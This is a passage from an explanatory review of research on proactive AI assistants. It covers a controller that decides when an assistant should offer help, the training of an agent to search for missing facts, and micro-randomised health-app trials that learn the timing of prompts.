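The controller represents the user's activity as a network of events, files, applications and websites. Each item has a list of numbers describing it, which the controller updates three times using the lists of directly linked items. If a user keeps returning to one script, for example, all those edits link to the script, so the controller doesn't have to infer from separate sentences that they concern the same file.

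The controller estimates whether the current event warrants help and scores the relevance of each linked file or other item. Liu and colleagues took the training labels from ProactiveBench's examples. They labeled an event as needing help if its example included a suggestion, and an item as relevant if the suggestion mentioned it.

With the controller, F1 rose for all 14 language models. On this benchmark, training this tiny separate program worked better than training the assistant itself. Llama 3.1 8B reached 72.1 per cent with the controller, compared with 66.3 for the version that Lu and colleagues had fine-tuned, and Qwen2 7B reached 70.7, compared with 66.5.

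As noted earlier, the trigger accounts for only 3.2 points of the average improvement of 16.7. The average scores under different set-ups show roughly where the rest came from:

| Set-up | Mean F1 (%) | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Original prompt | 57.3 | – |
| New instructions on style, model decides whether to speak | 61.3 | +4.0 |
| Relevant items and instructions for using them, model called at every event | 70.7 | +9.5 |
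| Controller also decides when to call the model | 74.0 | +3.2 |

The new style instructions call for one short sentence that starts with something concrete, such as a summary or a checklist, and this change alone made suggestions more acceptable to the benchmark's judge. The largest gain came with the list of relevant items. Its prompt also includes three worked examples and tells the model to treat the first item as what the user is working on, so the 9.5-point gain can't be attributed to the list alone.

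When Liu and colleagues replaced the list's contents with random items from the training data, F1 fell by 8.6 points. The correct items clearly mattered, but the drop probably overstates how much they help. The model was still prompted to build its suggestion around the first item, so part of the drop may have come from the random items misleading it.

The untrained Llama and Qwen2 beat their fine-tuned counterparts even without the trigger, scoring 68.5 and 68.0 per cent with the list when the harness called them at every event. When the researchers used the controller only to filter the fine-tuned models' suggestions, F1 rose by only 1.4 points for Llama and 0.9 for Qwen2, although this cut calls by 25 and 21 per cent.

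The gain is small partly because the controller isn't very good at detecting when to stay silent. Its AUC was 0.738 for identifying events that required help and 0.639 for events where any suggestion would be wrong. Both scores were the best of the nine triggers tested, but 0.639 isn't far above the 0.5 expected from guessing.

These results are evidence that the harness is one cause of poor initiative, mainly through the information it gives the model. They provide less evidence about planning, because the controller chooses only among items already linked to the current event. In the example of the moved meeting, the train ticket wouldn't be on the list, so the assistant would still have to think to look for it.

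### Learning what to look for

In *Asking for What Was Never Requested*, Levy, Yehudai and colleagues (2026) trained an agent to do this kind of searching. In one of their customer-service examples, a shopper wants to change the boots in an order to size 8 but can't remember the order number or email address. An ordinary agent asks for those details sixteen times and never changes the boots. The trained agent uses the shopper's name and ZIP code to find the account, then finds the order, then boots in the right size and material.

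Levy and colleagues call the search for the account horizontal proactivity, because the agent already knows enough to look for it. They call the search for the order vertical proactivity, because the agent can identify the order only after finding the account. In the example of the moved meeting, the assistant needs vertical proactivity once it has the ticket, because it can tell only from the arrival time that an earlier train is needed.

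The method splits the agent into a questioner, which asks for one piece of information at a time or stops, and a drafter, which adds each result to a working draft. Training updates only the questioner, so any change in the draft must come from its questions. The training data come from question-answering benchmarks that list the facts each answer requires and the order in which those facts depend on one another.

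To find out which questions are good, the researchers return to one point in a recorded attempt, sample eight different questions, and let the agent continue from each until it finishes. They prefer the question that led to a correct answer or, far more often, the one that led to the complete set of facts sooner. Suppose the travel assistant has just read the organiser's email and could next search the calendar, the inbox or the tickets. Continuing from each of the three would show that opening the ticket led to the missing facts, even though that step earned no reward by itself. This solves the credit-assignment problem by experiment, without a reward model or a judge.

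The trained questioner, an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3, found more of the required facts than the untrained version after the same number of questions. On MuSiQue, the benchmark with the longest chains of facts, it found 89.5 per cent, compared with 78.3 per cent for the untrained version. It also beat GPT-OSS-120B, a model 15 times larger, on two of the three benchmarks. A more limited result from the online shop described earlier is consistent with this. SAFARI also simulated the consequences of actions, and it improved most on the hardest tasks.

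Learning when to stop was harder. Levy and colleagues trained versions with different kinds of example, with these results on MuSiQue development tasks:

| Training | Gain in facts found (points) | Stops when finished (%) | Continues when unfinished (%) | Questions per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 15.3 | 96.4 | 6.3 |
| Imitating good decisions | +4.9 | 95.1 | 86.8 | 3.1 |
| Comparing questions | +16.7 | 98.7 | 86.0 | 2.5 |
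| Preferring to ask when unfinished | −0.5 | 10.1 | 99.6 | 7.0 |
| Both kinds of comparison | +15.7 | 42.7 | 94.2 | 4.2 |

An agent that continues at 86 per cent of unfinished steps has about a 55 per cent chance of getting through four in a row (0.86⁴). At 94.2 per cent, the chance is 79 per cent. The combined training therefore kept the agent going for longer, but also led it to ask more unnecessary questions once it had everything it needed.

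The extra facts didn't reliably improve the final answers. On MuSiQue, the answer score rose from 41.1 to 43.6 per cent, a change too small to distinguish from chance. The benefit was clearer when Levy and colleagues used the trained questioner in a shop's customer-service agent, without further training. The agent completed about a third of the tasks, compared with about an eighth with the untrained questioner and under a fifth with GPT-OSS-120B. That test had only 25 shopping tasks and used a simulated customer. On 17 airline tasks, the trained questioner did better than the untrained one but wasn't clearly different from GPT-OSS-120B.

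This is good evidence that better credit assignment can improve planning, since the model and its surroundings stayed the same. It doesn't show that the agent would start on its own, because every task begins with a request and the harness prompts the questioner after each result to decide whether to continue. The questioner also sends most of its questions to a database, so training gives it no incentive to learn when a person would welcome an interruption. The method also needs tasks whose necessary facts are known beforehand, and an ordinary inbox doesn't provide them.

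### Learning timing from real effects

Mobile-health researchers can train a system on what happens after a prompt, without first deciding which moments are right. They use micro-randomised trials, which repeatedly randomise whether a person gets a prompt, or which one. HeartSteps V1, a trial described in *Effect-Invariant Mechanisms for Policy Generalization*, used an app to encourage 37 adults to take short walks over 42 days. Up to five times a day, each person was randomly assigned to receive a suggestion or not. The app sent nothing if the person was unavailable, for example because they were already walking.

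The effect of a prompt is then the average outcome after a prompt minus the average outcome without one. Suppose an app is equally likely to send a prompt or not at every decision, and people walk an average of 300 steps in the half hour after a prompt and 250 when the app sends no prompt. The prompt adds 50 steps. Researchers can also calculate the effect separately for different situations. A prompt might add 80 steps when somebody is at a desk and 5 late in the evening, so the app should learn to favour sending prompts when people are at their desks.

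Acceptance scores give an agent credit for help the user didn't need. Randomly choosing whether to send a suggestion avoids this problem. Some people will walk anyway, but they appear in both the prompted and silent groups, so subtracting the silent group's result from the prompted group's removes their effect. Random choice also produces a lot of evidence from few people. HeartSteps V1 had up to 7,770 decisions to randomise (37 people × 42 days × 5 decisions a day).

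The outcome has to come soon after the prompt and be easy to measure. *A pilot effectiveness study of a just-in-time micro-randomized controlled trial* compares what parents and children do in the 60 minutes after a prompt. *Reminder Strategies to Improve Meal-Logging Adherence* checks whether people log a meal within two hours of one of three reminders. Randomizing repeatedly also lets researchers see whether a reminder becomes less effective over time, which tests of a single intervention can't measure.

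A much larger trial used such outcomes to train a system while it ran. Lee, Hegde and colleagues (2026), in *A Personalized Exercise Assistant Using Reinforcement Learning*, enrolled 13,463 Fitbit users for 60 days. One group got no exercise messages, another got random ones, and another got messages chosen by fixed rules from a survey about each person's obstacles and preferred time of day. For the last group, a learning system chose one of six themes and either a morning or an afternoon delivery. Its reward was:

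r = (steps in the next 24 hours − usual steps) / usual steps

After one month, people in the learning group walked 296 more steps a day than those who got no messages, and 218 more than those who got random ones. After two months, they walked 210 more steps a day than the no-message group, and their lead over the random-message group was no longer statistically significant. The fixed rules did no better than random messages, which suggests that asking people in advance when they want help isn't enough to get the timing right.

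The trial shows that a system can learn from real effects on a large scale, but it is weaker evidence about timing. The system learned the theme and the delivery time together, so we can't tell which helped. It also had to send one message every day. Lee and colleagues describe its exploration setting in contradictory ways, and on one reading it chose at random at least 70 per cent of the time, which would have limited any advantage over the random group. The main analysis covered only 7,711 of the people enrolled.

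*Effective monitoring of online AI decision-making algorithms in just-in-time adaptive interventions* (Trella, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) describes faults in two other trials where a learning system could decide not to send a prompt. Early in Oralytics, a 70-day trial that collected data from electric toothbrushes, staff noticed that very few people had any prompts scheduled. The learning system was working correctly, but the software around it hadn't waited for all the schedules and had sent some people blank ones. Anyone looking only at the missing prompts could have concluded that the system had learned to be passive. In MiWaves, the other trial, a mismatch in the list of participants caused one person to receive the decision meant for another.

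These health systems show that developers can train timing when the reward measures a real effect. The systems choose among a few prepared messages, so they don't test whether an agent can find a problem or plan a solution. As An argues, general assistants have no agreed outcome to use as a reward, but a developer could still randomise some decisions. For example, the travel assistant could randomly send a non-urgent message at once or hold it until the user's next break, then record whether the user dealt with the problem that day and how long they took to return to work.

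Rare needs would be harder to study. HeartSteps V1 could randomise up to five decisions per person per day. If a moved meeting clashes with a user's ticket once in 100 days, a trial would need 500 times as many people, or about 18,500, to collect the same number of decisions in the same time. A large company could recruit that many, but to measure the full value of warning users about the clash, it would have to withhold the warning from some of them and let them miss their meetings.
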